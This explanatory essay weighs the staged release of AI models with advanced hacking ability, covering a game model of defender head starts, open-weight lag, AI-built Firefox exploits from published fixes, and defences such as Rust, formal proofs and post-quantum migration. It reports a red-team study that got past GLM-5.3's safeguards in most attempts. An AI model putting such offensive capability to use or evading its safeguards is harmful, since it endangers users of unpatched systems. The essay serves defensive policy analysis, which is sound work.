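*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of an AI model as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and can either keep its new model from both sides or give it to the defender and decide how many weeks to wait before releasing it to everyone. The attacker has to use the previous model during the wait. A wait of zero weeks is an ordinary public release.

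The attacker and the defender then race over one, two or three flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users gradually install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then use it every week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit from it.

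Each of these attempts succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the AI model, except shipping, which always works. A week of exploitation does one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of machines that still lack the patch.

Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find the best move for each side in every situation. This gives the expected damage for each waiting time. The laboratory then picks the waiting time with the best result for the defender, after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

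### Adding up the steps

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. For Claude Mythos Preview, the weekly rates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. If both sides have this model, the average times for one flaw are:

- Exploit ready: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks
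- Patch shipped: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The defender is more likely to succeed at writing or testing a patch than the attacker is at building an exploit, but the defender has more steps to complete. On average, the exploit is ready three weeks before the patch ships.

An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, finds flaws at a rate of 0.22 per week and builds exploits at 0.14 per week. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it then takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks, and the patch ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

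The same sums for the older models in the paper show that the attacker's lead is recent:

| Model that both sides use | Exploit ready (weeks) | Patch shipped (weeks) | Ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | Defender, by 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | Defender, by 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | Attacker, by 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
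| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 |

Every rate rose from one model to the next. Exploit-building had the largest proportional increase, from 0.04 to 0.26, while patch-testing rose from 0.12 to 0.37.

These times don't include installing the patches. Landolt and colleagues assume that a shipped patch reaches another ninth of all machines each week, so on average all machines have it about 19 weeks after the start. An attacker limited to Opus 4.6 would therefore find about five in six machines unpatched when the exploit is ready.

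The head start is still valuable, because an attacker with Mythos Preview would have had three weeks in which no machine had the patch. If every step took its average time, the head start would cut the damage from about 7.6 units to about 3.1.

### The best waiting time

Better models did not help the defender much when both sides got them at the same time. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Welfare is the negative of the damage, minus a small penalty for the defender's work. Both sides sped up, but users installed patches no faster.

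Leaving the attacker on Opus 4.6 while the defender had Mythos Preview raised welfare to −9.47. For two flaws, the best waiting time was 24 rounds, or 168 days. That gained 3.48 units over a public release and lowered attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. For one flaw, it was 12 rounds. The defender can attempt only one step a week, so two patches take about 20 weeks, which probably explains most of the difference.

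Withholding the stronger model from both sides did worse than giving the defender a head start. It limited the attacker to the weaker model, but it limited the defender too.

### How solid is the figure of 168 days?

Nobody has measured the weekly rates. Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from each AI model's test results.

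The researchers then drew new rates 150 times from the range of the panel's answers. Some head start was best in 95% of the draws for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and in at least 80% for earlier steps. This check accounts for disagreement within the panel, but the panel is five copies of one model, which could all make the same mistake.

The rate for building an exploit from a patch looks too low. The panel put it at 0.29 for Mythos Preview, which means an exploit takes more than three weeks on average, but in Anthropic's own test the model built eight Firefox exploits from patches in about half a day. The attacker in the game may therefore be too slow. This rate hardly affects the results, but the general rate for building exploits affects them much more.

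The best length for the head start also depends on how much the laboratory loses from each week of delay. No public data exist on this loss, so Landolt and colleagues looked for the range of values in which the best waiting time was neither zero nor the maximum, and chose 0.05 units a week from that range. A laboratory that loses more by waiting should release sooner. The 168-day figure is therefore an illustration, and the finding that some head start is better than none is more robust.

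The installation time is better supported because it comes from a survey in which software companies took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw. But in the game, every machine is patched within 63 days, so the average wait is only about 32 days. If installation proceeds steadily and averages 63 days, it takes 18 weeks to reach every machine, and full protection comes after about 28 weeks instead of 19. Even this estimate excludes machines whose owners never install patches.

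The researchers also considered only three flaws, which is very few, because the calculation grows quickly with each one added. Their pace of one step a week is far too slow for a company like Mozilla, which can put a hundred people on its flaws at once. It may be about right for a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings, but at that pace a queue of thirty reports would take years, which is longer than any laboratory will wait.

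Two other simplifications bias the game's results in opposite directions. The defender always knows how far the attacker has got, which no real defender does. The attacker only wants to do damage and ignores expense, so the game probably has too many attacks.

The length of a head start depends most on the assumption that the attacker can get the new capability only from the laboratory, but real attackers can also wait for another company to release a similar model.

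### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the easiest substitute to get, so their lag behind closed models limits how long a head start can last. The AI Security Institute measured this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

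The lower figure comes from short tasks and the higher one from long attacks. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular security skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

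DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks but did much worse on the network, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had never been among the strongest for security work. AISI treats the comparison on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

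The security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap more to poor planning and unreliability over long operations than to missing knowledge. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had solved any of the firm's long scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has since solved some too.

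Official testers found the same unreliability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

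The AI Security Institute reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did the same within about four months, though only once in ten tries. But it was much further behind at building exploits. In ExploitBench, the test on 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, Kimi K3 never took full control, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

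The lag is therefore shorter for an attacker who needs only one success and can fail many times. Failed attempts are also getting cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### When did open models catch up with Mythos Preview?

The AISI figures predate GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the files for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That two-week period ended on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

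Anthropic's researchers saw this as the end of the head start. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. They also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in portraying GLM-5.3 as dangerous.

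Independent measurements suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a combined index of security tests by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, which was January or February, before Mythos Preview.
- AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 solved 3 of Irregular's 13 long scenarios at least once. This was the firm's best result for an open-weight model, but still behind the leading ones.

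If the lag on Epoch AI's index also holds for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it in October or November. Open-weight models seem to trail further in security than in general ability, where Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in the first part of 2026.

The table compares the time defenders need with the time they may have had. The first three rows use the average times per flaw for a defender with Mythos Preview.

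| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| Until the patch ships | 71 |
| Until every machine has it, at the game's rate of installation | 134 |
| Until every machine has it, if installation averages 63 days | 197 |
| Best head start in the game, for two flaws | 168 |
| From Mythos Preview's announcement to the planned release of GLM-5.3's files | 143 |
| Lag of open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | about 183 to 213 |

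A defender with one flaw to fix had enough time to ship the patch, but perhaps not enough for everyone to install it. Some launch partners in Project Glasswing had longer because they received the model several weeks before the announcement. The 150 or so organisations that joined in June had less than three months before GLM-5.3's planned release.

### After the head start

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each. Unlike Anthropic's earlier Firefox exploits, these worked on the whole browser and could read a file on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

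Preparing and running the experiment cost over $100,000, so the $1,000 figure covers repeating an attack, not developing the method. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The Firefox attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping fixes faster and keeping them private until release, which would help defenders even after attackers have caught up.

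Despite such results, no obvious disaster followed the end of the head start. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model in April. He based this on how little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's files came out. By the end of October, after the PHP emergency and other serious disclosures, he still largely held this view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

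A quiet month is weak evidence for or against the value of a head start. Attackers may need more than a month to put a new model to use, and some break-ins take months to discover. GLM-5.3 may also be weaker than Mythos Preview at the work that matters to criminals. Or the head start may have worked, with defenders fixing the flaws most useful to attackers in time.

The AI Security Institute found in December that the best closed models keep improving, so defenders may also get a new head start when the old one ends. The game covers only a single release, and Landolt and colleagues leave repeated releases to future work.

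If a new model comes out every few months, attackers could stay about half a year behind defenders indefinitely. That lead would help a company that can fix one batch of flaws before the next model finds another. It would help open-source volunteers less, because they already have more reports than they can handle.

### Which attackers does a restriction delay?

Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. A government can steal a restricted model's files, train its own model on the restricted model's answers, or buy access through a middleman. A volunteer maintainer can't do any of these things, so restricting a model may delay volunteers longer than it delays governments.

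*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem by dividing the potential users of a dual-use AI model into three groups: sophisticated attackers, who actively look for substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get; and a large, scattered group of defenders. Under a restriction, each group finds a substitute at some rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate public release benefits a group only while it would otherwise have lacked a substitute, so the expected gain at time t is the AI model's usefulness to that group multiplied by e^(−λt).

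In the paper's main example, sophisticated attackers have λ = 0.95 and would wait 1.05 years on average to get such a model another way, while defenders have λ = 0.70 and would wait 1.43 years. Suppose the model has a usefulness of 1 for everyone. After one year, an immediate release has added e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 for the sophisticated attackers and e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full 1, because they had almost no other way to get the model.

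So a release could help maintainers more than spies, but help petty criminals most. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the petty criminals do and how many defenders use their access to get fixes installed. Running the model can also be difficult. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips, which a small hospital does not have.

In the extreme case, a government already has an equivalent model, so keeping the model from the public does not weaken that government and deprives defenders of a tool. The restriction can still be right if it stops enough other misuse, or if release could cause irreversible harm.

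### Will the protection arrive in time?

For a head start to give defenders exclusive protection, they have to put their fixes in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calculates the probability of this as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which the selected defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the attackers' rate of finding substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The first factor is the chance that the defenders beat the attackers if the public release never comes. The second is the chance that one side or the other finishes within the head start.

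The first row below uses the rates from the paper's main example. The second shortens the attackers' average wait to five months, roughly the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3, and the third also makes the defenders slow.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Success within 168 days | Success with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 58% | 72% |
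| 4.8 months | 5 months | 46% | 51% |
| 24 months | 5 months | 13% | 17% |

A longer head start barely helps slow defenders, because attackers usually find a substitute long before those defenders finish deploying fixes. Faster deployment helps them far more. The formula is somewhat pessimistic about open-weight releases, since it allows a substitute to appear on the first day. If a substitute always took exactly five months to appear and nothing else ended the head start, defenders who need 4.8 months on average would succeed about 65% of the time.

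Commey also compares four policies: permanent restriction, a head start followed by public release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with few restrictions. In this comparison, safeguards that an expert can remove still have some value because they may stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

In the main example, a head start did slightly better than open release with safeguards. The best length was 1.72 years, but the calculation allowed no more than two years, and the paper warns against treating the number as a recommendation. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and open release with few restrictions in 6.8%.

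The inputs are assumptions, not measurements, so these shares are not probabilities. Permanent restriction won 32.3% of the time when the paper used a wider range of inputs, and 7.7% when it used a narrower range. Restriction did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

A company will not necessarily choose the policy that is best for society. Landolt and colleagues worry that a laboratory will release too early because it bears the burden of waiting while others get the protection. Commey points out that a company can also earn money from restricted access, and may keep the restrictions after they have stopped protecting anyone.

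For this reason, Commey wants laboratories to tie a head start to results, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, not just to a date. Even if a laboratory follows this rule for its own model, it cannot make a competitor wait until the patches are ready.

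## Which kinds of work help repair more than attack?

Once attackers have a model as good as the defenders', defensive work keeps its value only if attackers gain little from copying it. Searching released software for flaws does badly by this standard, because both sides can run the search and a published fix exposes everyone who has not installed it. Four other kinds of work do better, though the evidence for them is uneven.

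| Work | Why the same tool helps attackers little | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking code before release | Nobody is running the code yet | Single cases; the size of the benefit rests on argument |
| Using memory-safe languages | A whole class of flaws is missing | Measured for new code; mainly argument for translating old code |
| Proving software correct | No search can find a flaw that a sound proof rules out | Measured on small programs; argument alone for cheap proofs of ordinary software |
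| Shipping and installing fixes faster | Attackers have nothing to install | Measured delays; weak before-and-after counts for paid help |

### Checking code before anyone runs it

An agent can read each change to a program before release and report mistakes to the programmer, who still remembers the code. If the project is open source, an attacker with the same agent can read the change too, but has nobody to attack because users don't have the change yet. After release, the attacker can find only the mistakes that the earlier check missed.

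Defenders may still run the same tool less often than attackers do. Suppose a new version contains 20 flaws, and each pass of the agent independently finds any given flaw half the time. One pass before release leaves ten flaws on average, and an attacker who then makes five passes will find nearly all of them. Five passes before release leave fewer than one on average. Real passes would overlap more, so extra ones would help both sides less. Still, a company that checks only once to save money is vulnerable to attackers who check more, and a stronger model may find more flaws in the same release a few months later.

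Programmers also have to deal with false alarms, and AI is increasing the amount of code they need to check. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites expert warnings that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities over 10% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 AI-written changes would include more than 100 with a vulnerability, and a check that caught 90% of those would still miss at least ten.

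Google found a flaw in SQLite before the code shipped, which shows that the method can work. Another example is HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. The work took about 60 hours, and the US standards agency NIST was still evaluating the scheme, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system was affected, so nobody had to patch anything. These cases show how early checking saves work, but they don't show how many attacks it prevents.

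### Removing a whole class of mistakes

C and C++ leave memory management largely to the programmer, which is how use-after-free flaws arise. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. The compiler rejects some before the program runs, and checks in the running program stop it before it makes others. A better flaw-finding model does not help an attacker find a mistake that the language does not allow. Prevention is especially valuable because AI can be much worse at repairing such flaws than at exploiting them.

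Google's Android team reported in November 2025 that memory flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, from 76% in 2019. It estimated about 0.2 such flaws per million lines of Rust, against roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, which the team fixed before release, in about five million lines. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the difference is too large to be only luck.

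Android achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving the old code alone. The team reasoned that most memory flaws are in recent code, because people find and fix the older ones over time. That was a sensible way to spend money when searching for flaws was slow, but it is harder to justify now that AI finds flaws that have been in widely used programs for decades.

DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for "Translating All C to Rust", aims to convert old C code to Rust automatically, using AI models together with conventional program analysis. When DARPA announced it in 2024, the goal was translations as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. That has yet to be shown, and the case for rewriting old software on a large scale still rests mainly on argument rather than evidence.

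Translating C into Rust is hard because C code does not record which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory. A translator has to work that out or mark the new code "unsafe", which lifts some of Rust's restrictions and loses much of the benefit. The new program must also behave like the old one. AI-written patches often fail to preserve a program's behavior, and a translation changes far more lines than a patch does.

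Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as a missing check on who may read a file. And a program that stops itself when it hits an error becomes unavailable. In November 2025, an unhandled error in Rust code at Cloudflare contributed to an outage that took many websites offline. An outage is much better than a break-in, but for the first hour it might disrupt a hospital just as much.

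### Proving that a program does what it should

A machine-checked proof can guarantee more than a safe language. One person writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Another person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program checks every step, so nobody needs to trust the proof's author. If the theorem is true, an attacker with the same AI cannot find an exception to it.

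Verifying software by proof used to take enormous effort. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers published their proof in 2009. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had some 200,000. The work took around 20 person-years, including the tools. AI that writes long proofs could reduce this work, so many people now expect verified software to spread.

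The specification is harder to automate. For the video library, one might prove that the program never touches memory outside its own, but a program that refuses every video also satisfies this. Requiring the program to play all valid videos means defining a valid video, and an AI that writes both the definition and the program can make the same mistake in both. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a similar point about mathematical results in his blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), writing that machine-checked proofs remain very sensitive to how the theorem is stated and that a human expert often has to check the statement.

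Even a good specification depends on assumptions about everything around the program. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems that other researchers had proved correct, and found 16 bugs caused by faulty assumptions, including mistakes in specifications and in the unproved code that connected the systems to the outside world. Attackers with AI would look in the same places. A proof therefore helps most when what it doesn't cover is small enough to check by other means.

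Formal proof suits components whose intended behavior can be described briefly, such as an encryption routine or the layer that keeps one program out of another's memory, but a web browser has no such description. The claim that AI will soon make proofs easy to produce for ordinary commercial software has been argued but not demonstrated. AI's success in mathematics is only partial evidence for it, since mathematicians usually start with a short statement whose meaning they already agree on.

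### Getting fixes onto machines

Faster installation passes the test most clearly, because its value rises as attackers improve. Assume that users install a fix at a steady pace over T days, and that a working exploit appears e days after release. If e is less than T, the average machine is exposed for

(T − e)² / (2T) days.

The table uses a slow schedule of 63 days, the average from the survey that Landolt and colleagues' game draws on, and a fast schedule of seven days.

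| Exploit appears after | Installation takes 63 days | Installation takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19 days exposed | none |
| 1 day | 31 days exposed | 2.6 days exposed |

The faster schedule cuts each machine's exposure by 19 days against slow attackers and by about 28 days against fast ones. The example leaves out owners who never install anything, for whom only automatic updates or a new machine would help.

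Fast updates have their own dangers, because a faulty update that reaches every machine at once can do as much damage as an attack, and a criminal who gets control of the update system can send malware to everybody. Companies can limit both risks by updating a small share of machines first and watching what happens, which delays the full rollout by a day or two. Some of the delay also comes before users are involved, as with the Firefox fixes that were public before their release, and that gap can be closed without users having to do anything.

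Fixes to open-source software often have to wait until a maintainer has time. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives projects $10,000 each and trains their maintainers in security. In August 2025 GitHub reported that its first 71 projects had fixed more than 1,100 flaws flagged by an automatic scanner. The grants come to roughly $650 per fix, before the cost of the training. GitHub had no comparison group, and scanner findings are often minor, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of fixing serious flaws. But the money pays for the time of people who know the code, which is of no use to an attacker, whereas paying for another few thousand flaw reports would give attackers something they could use.

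### Cryptography had its replacement ready

Websites and banks rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret. The older systems depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. No such computer exists yet, but cryptographers have already designed replacements that rest on different problems. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for the switch that run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

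On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods, could be at risk. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

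An attacker with the same AI could use these weaknesses against the old systems, but not against someone who has switched. Switching also reveals less than patching, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, while the new standards had been public for two years and contain no information about what the AI found.

Most of the remaining work is installation. On 2 December, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to make their own switch in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*,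 notes that those systems already faced a deadline of 1 January.

The NSA (2026) warns that the algorithms a device uses to check its own built-in software may be hard or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the hardware. It also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Switching to new encryption will protect future messages but not those already copied.

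The replacement is under attack as well. In November Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who reviewed the results, describes a new quantum attack that is far from practical, since it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break the smallest versions of two NIST standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends switching to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers could break the old systems. It also wants designers to make algorithms easy to replace and to combine algorithms based on different mathematics.

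That advice assumes there will be something to switch to. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI might break public-key encryption because such encryption depends on unproved mathematical assumptions. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), accepts that this could happen but otherwise thinks the timing could not be better, because the world is already changing its algorithms and can still choose the ones that survive.

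Software in general has no such replacement ready. Cryptographers had only a few algorithms to replace and years of warning about quantum computers, and the defence they built against them happened to work against a different threat.

### Should the research slow down?

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Other researchers can still learn from the announcement that there is something to find, and that hint can greatly help someone with AI agents. But without the announcement, owners would have had little reason to hurry to adopt the defence that already existed. Publishing the warning and keeping the mathematics private seems a reasonable compromise.

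VandeHei writes that the findings alarmed the NSA and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

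Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived serious attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is old in her field.

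Her case is strongest for research on the new standards. Finding a weakness there before everyone has switched is a form of pre-release checking, and it could spare people a second switch. Defenders would learn much less from another attack on RSA, because they already know they should leave it, while the notes would be valuable to a thief. Defenders would therefore lose little from a pause limited to the old systems, but it might be hard to enforce, since the same people, models and techniques can work on both old and new systems.

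### Two plans for public money

Two think tanks have proposed ways for the US government to help defenders. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, written by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts with access to models. The CSIS report, by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams, focuses more on defenders who lack money.

| | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | CSIS |
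|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | Federal agencies, their contractors and critical infrastructure | Open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, as well as the government |
| Checking before release | Add AI review to the government's own software development and to NIST's guidance | Set security requirements for software the government buys |
| Repair and installation | Fix government-owned software; build AI that suggests other protection where patching is infeasible | Ask Congress to fund finding and patching flaws; share general-purpose patches |
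| Source of the models | Negotiated agreements with AI companies, including for cheaper models | Companies, encouraged to open some of their tools |

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt found that Project Glasswing does not cover some government software, which no outside vendor or volunteer will repair because the government owns it. The government also maintains this software and often uses it, which removes most of the handovers that slow repair elsewhere. They also acknowledge that hospitals and utilities cannot keep stopping their machines for updates, and note that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

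They also want federal agencies to scale up AI systems that break into networks with permission, but this idea does worse on the test. A criminal could use the same systems, so the benefit depends on agencies quickly fixing the weaknesses they find.

CSIS's proposal comes closer to addressing the worst bottleneck because it would fund ongoing work on open-source software. CSIS acknowledges that the best results for AI defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the report, and Google would probably sell some of the tools, so the recommendations that involve buying AI need the closest scrutiny, while funding maintainers' time is easier to defend.

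Neither plan specifies an amount of funding, and neither includes proofs or rewriting software in memory-safe languages, which would protect machines for longer than any batch of patches. CSIS does make one recommendation that costs almost nothing. It says the government should not keep a flaw secret for spying if officials find it while reviewing a new model before release, because a rival could probably find the same flaw within months.

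## Does the same problem arise when AI looks for loopholes in law?

A tax code resembles a large old program. Many people have added to it over decades, no one understands all of it, and some readers study it for mistakes they can use. A loophole is conduct that the text of a law permits even though it defeats the law's purpose. *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier's 2021 essay for the Belfer Center, extends the idea of hacking from computers to any system of rules. On this view, a loophole is a vulnerability, a tax-avoidance scheme is an exploit, and amendments and rulings are patches. In his summary for the Belfer Center, the hackers are accountants and tax lawyers.

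He expected AI to find loopholes faster and on a larger scale than people can. Experiments since then suggest that AI can find some, but fixing them works differently in law than in software, and law is better protected in a few respects.

### One loophole from use to closure

In 1984 the US Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act, which made it easier to sell cheap copies of drugs. The law also gave patent owners some protection. If an owner sued the maker of a copy, the regulator had to wait up to 30 months before approving the copy. Drug companies then found that they could register further patents, sue again and get another 30 months. If the second suit came 20 months after the first, it could keep the copy off the market until month 50, even if the second patent later proved worthless.

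The Federal Trade Commission recommended in 2002 that each copy face only one such delay. Congress adopted that limit in 2003, 19 years after the original law.

Some drug companies also held off competition by paying the maker of a copy to stay out of the market for a time. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments can violate competition law, but Congress has never banned them outright. Other companies moved patients to a slightly altered version of a drug before copies of the old one arrived. Bills against this were still pending in Congress in 2026, according to *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026).

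Lawmakers sometimes leave a loophole open after announcing that they will close it. The "Double Irish" let multinational companies move profits through two Irish subsidiaries, one of them managed from a tax haven, and pay very little tax. In October 2014, Ireland announced that it would close the arrangement to new companies from January 2015 but let existing users continue until the end of 2020. A software maintainer would be unlikely to give known attackers six more years, but these companies were breaking no law, and many employed people in Ireland.

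### Can AI find tax schemes?

*OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes Shelter Check, a defensive AI system that Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed in 2022. It would help the tax authorities, Congress and the courts find tax avoidance schemes before accountants and lawyers do.

To see how close AI was to this, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, turned 36 known American schemes into a test. Most came from a public register kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Public sources leave out the working details, so each scheme took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. The models had three main jobs:

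- Fill in a missing step. The best models gave the right step in slightly over half of the cases.
- Invent a whole scheme from the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new.
- Recognise a scheme that cannot work. The researchers altered one step in each scheme so that it would certainly fail. Three newer models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken schemes "viable".

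A scheme is "viable" here if it has enough legal support that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, even if a court would reject it. Many real schemes are viable but wrong, and their users hope that nobody will audit them.

The models' errors on broken schemes matter more than their modest scores for invention, because tax schemes are hard to check. An agent looking for software flaws can run the program and see whether it crashes, but checking a tax scheme requires legal research, and many of the people qualified to do it charge over $1,000 an hour. AI graders were a poor substitute. Their grades had a correlation of at most 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A tax authority using these models would therefore have received many worthless reports, much as open-source maintainers do.

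Blair-Stanek and colleagues put the yearly cost of avoidance schemes at over $600 billion. The IRS estimate they cite covers all unpaid tax, including tax on income that people fail to report, so the schemes must cost less.

### Flaws that take effect at once

Most tax schemes cost a government money gradually. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, were more worried about flaws that could stop a government from working. They define a legal zero-day by five conditions:

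- It is a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact.
- It takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
- It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law does not count.
- It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
- It takes weeks or months to put right.

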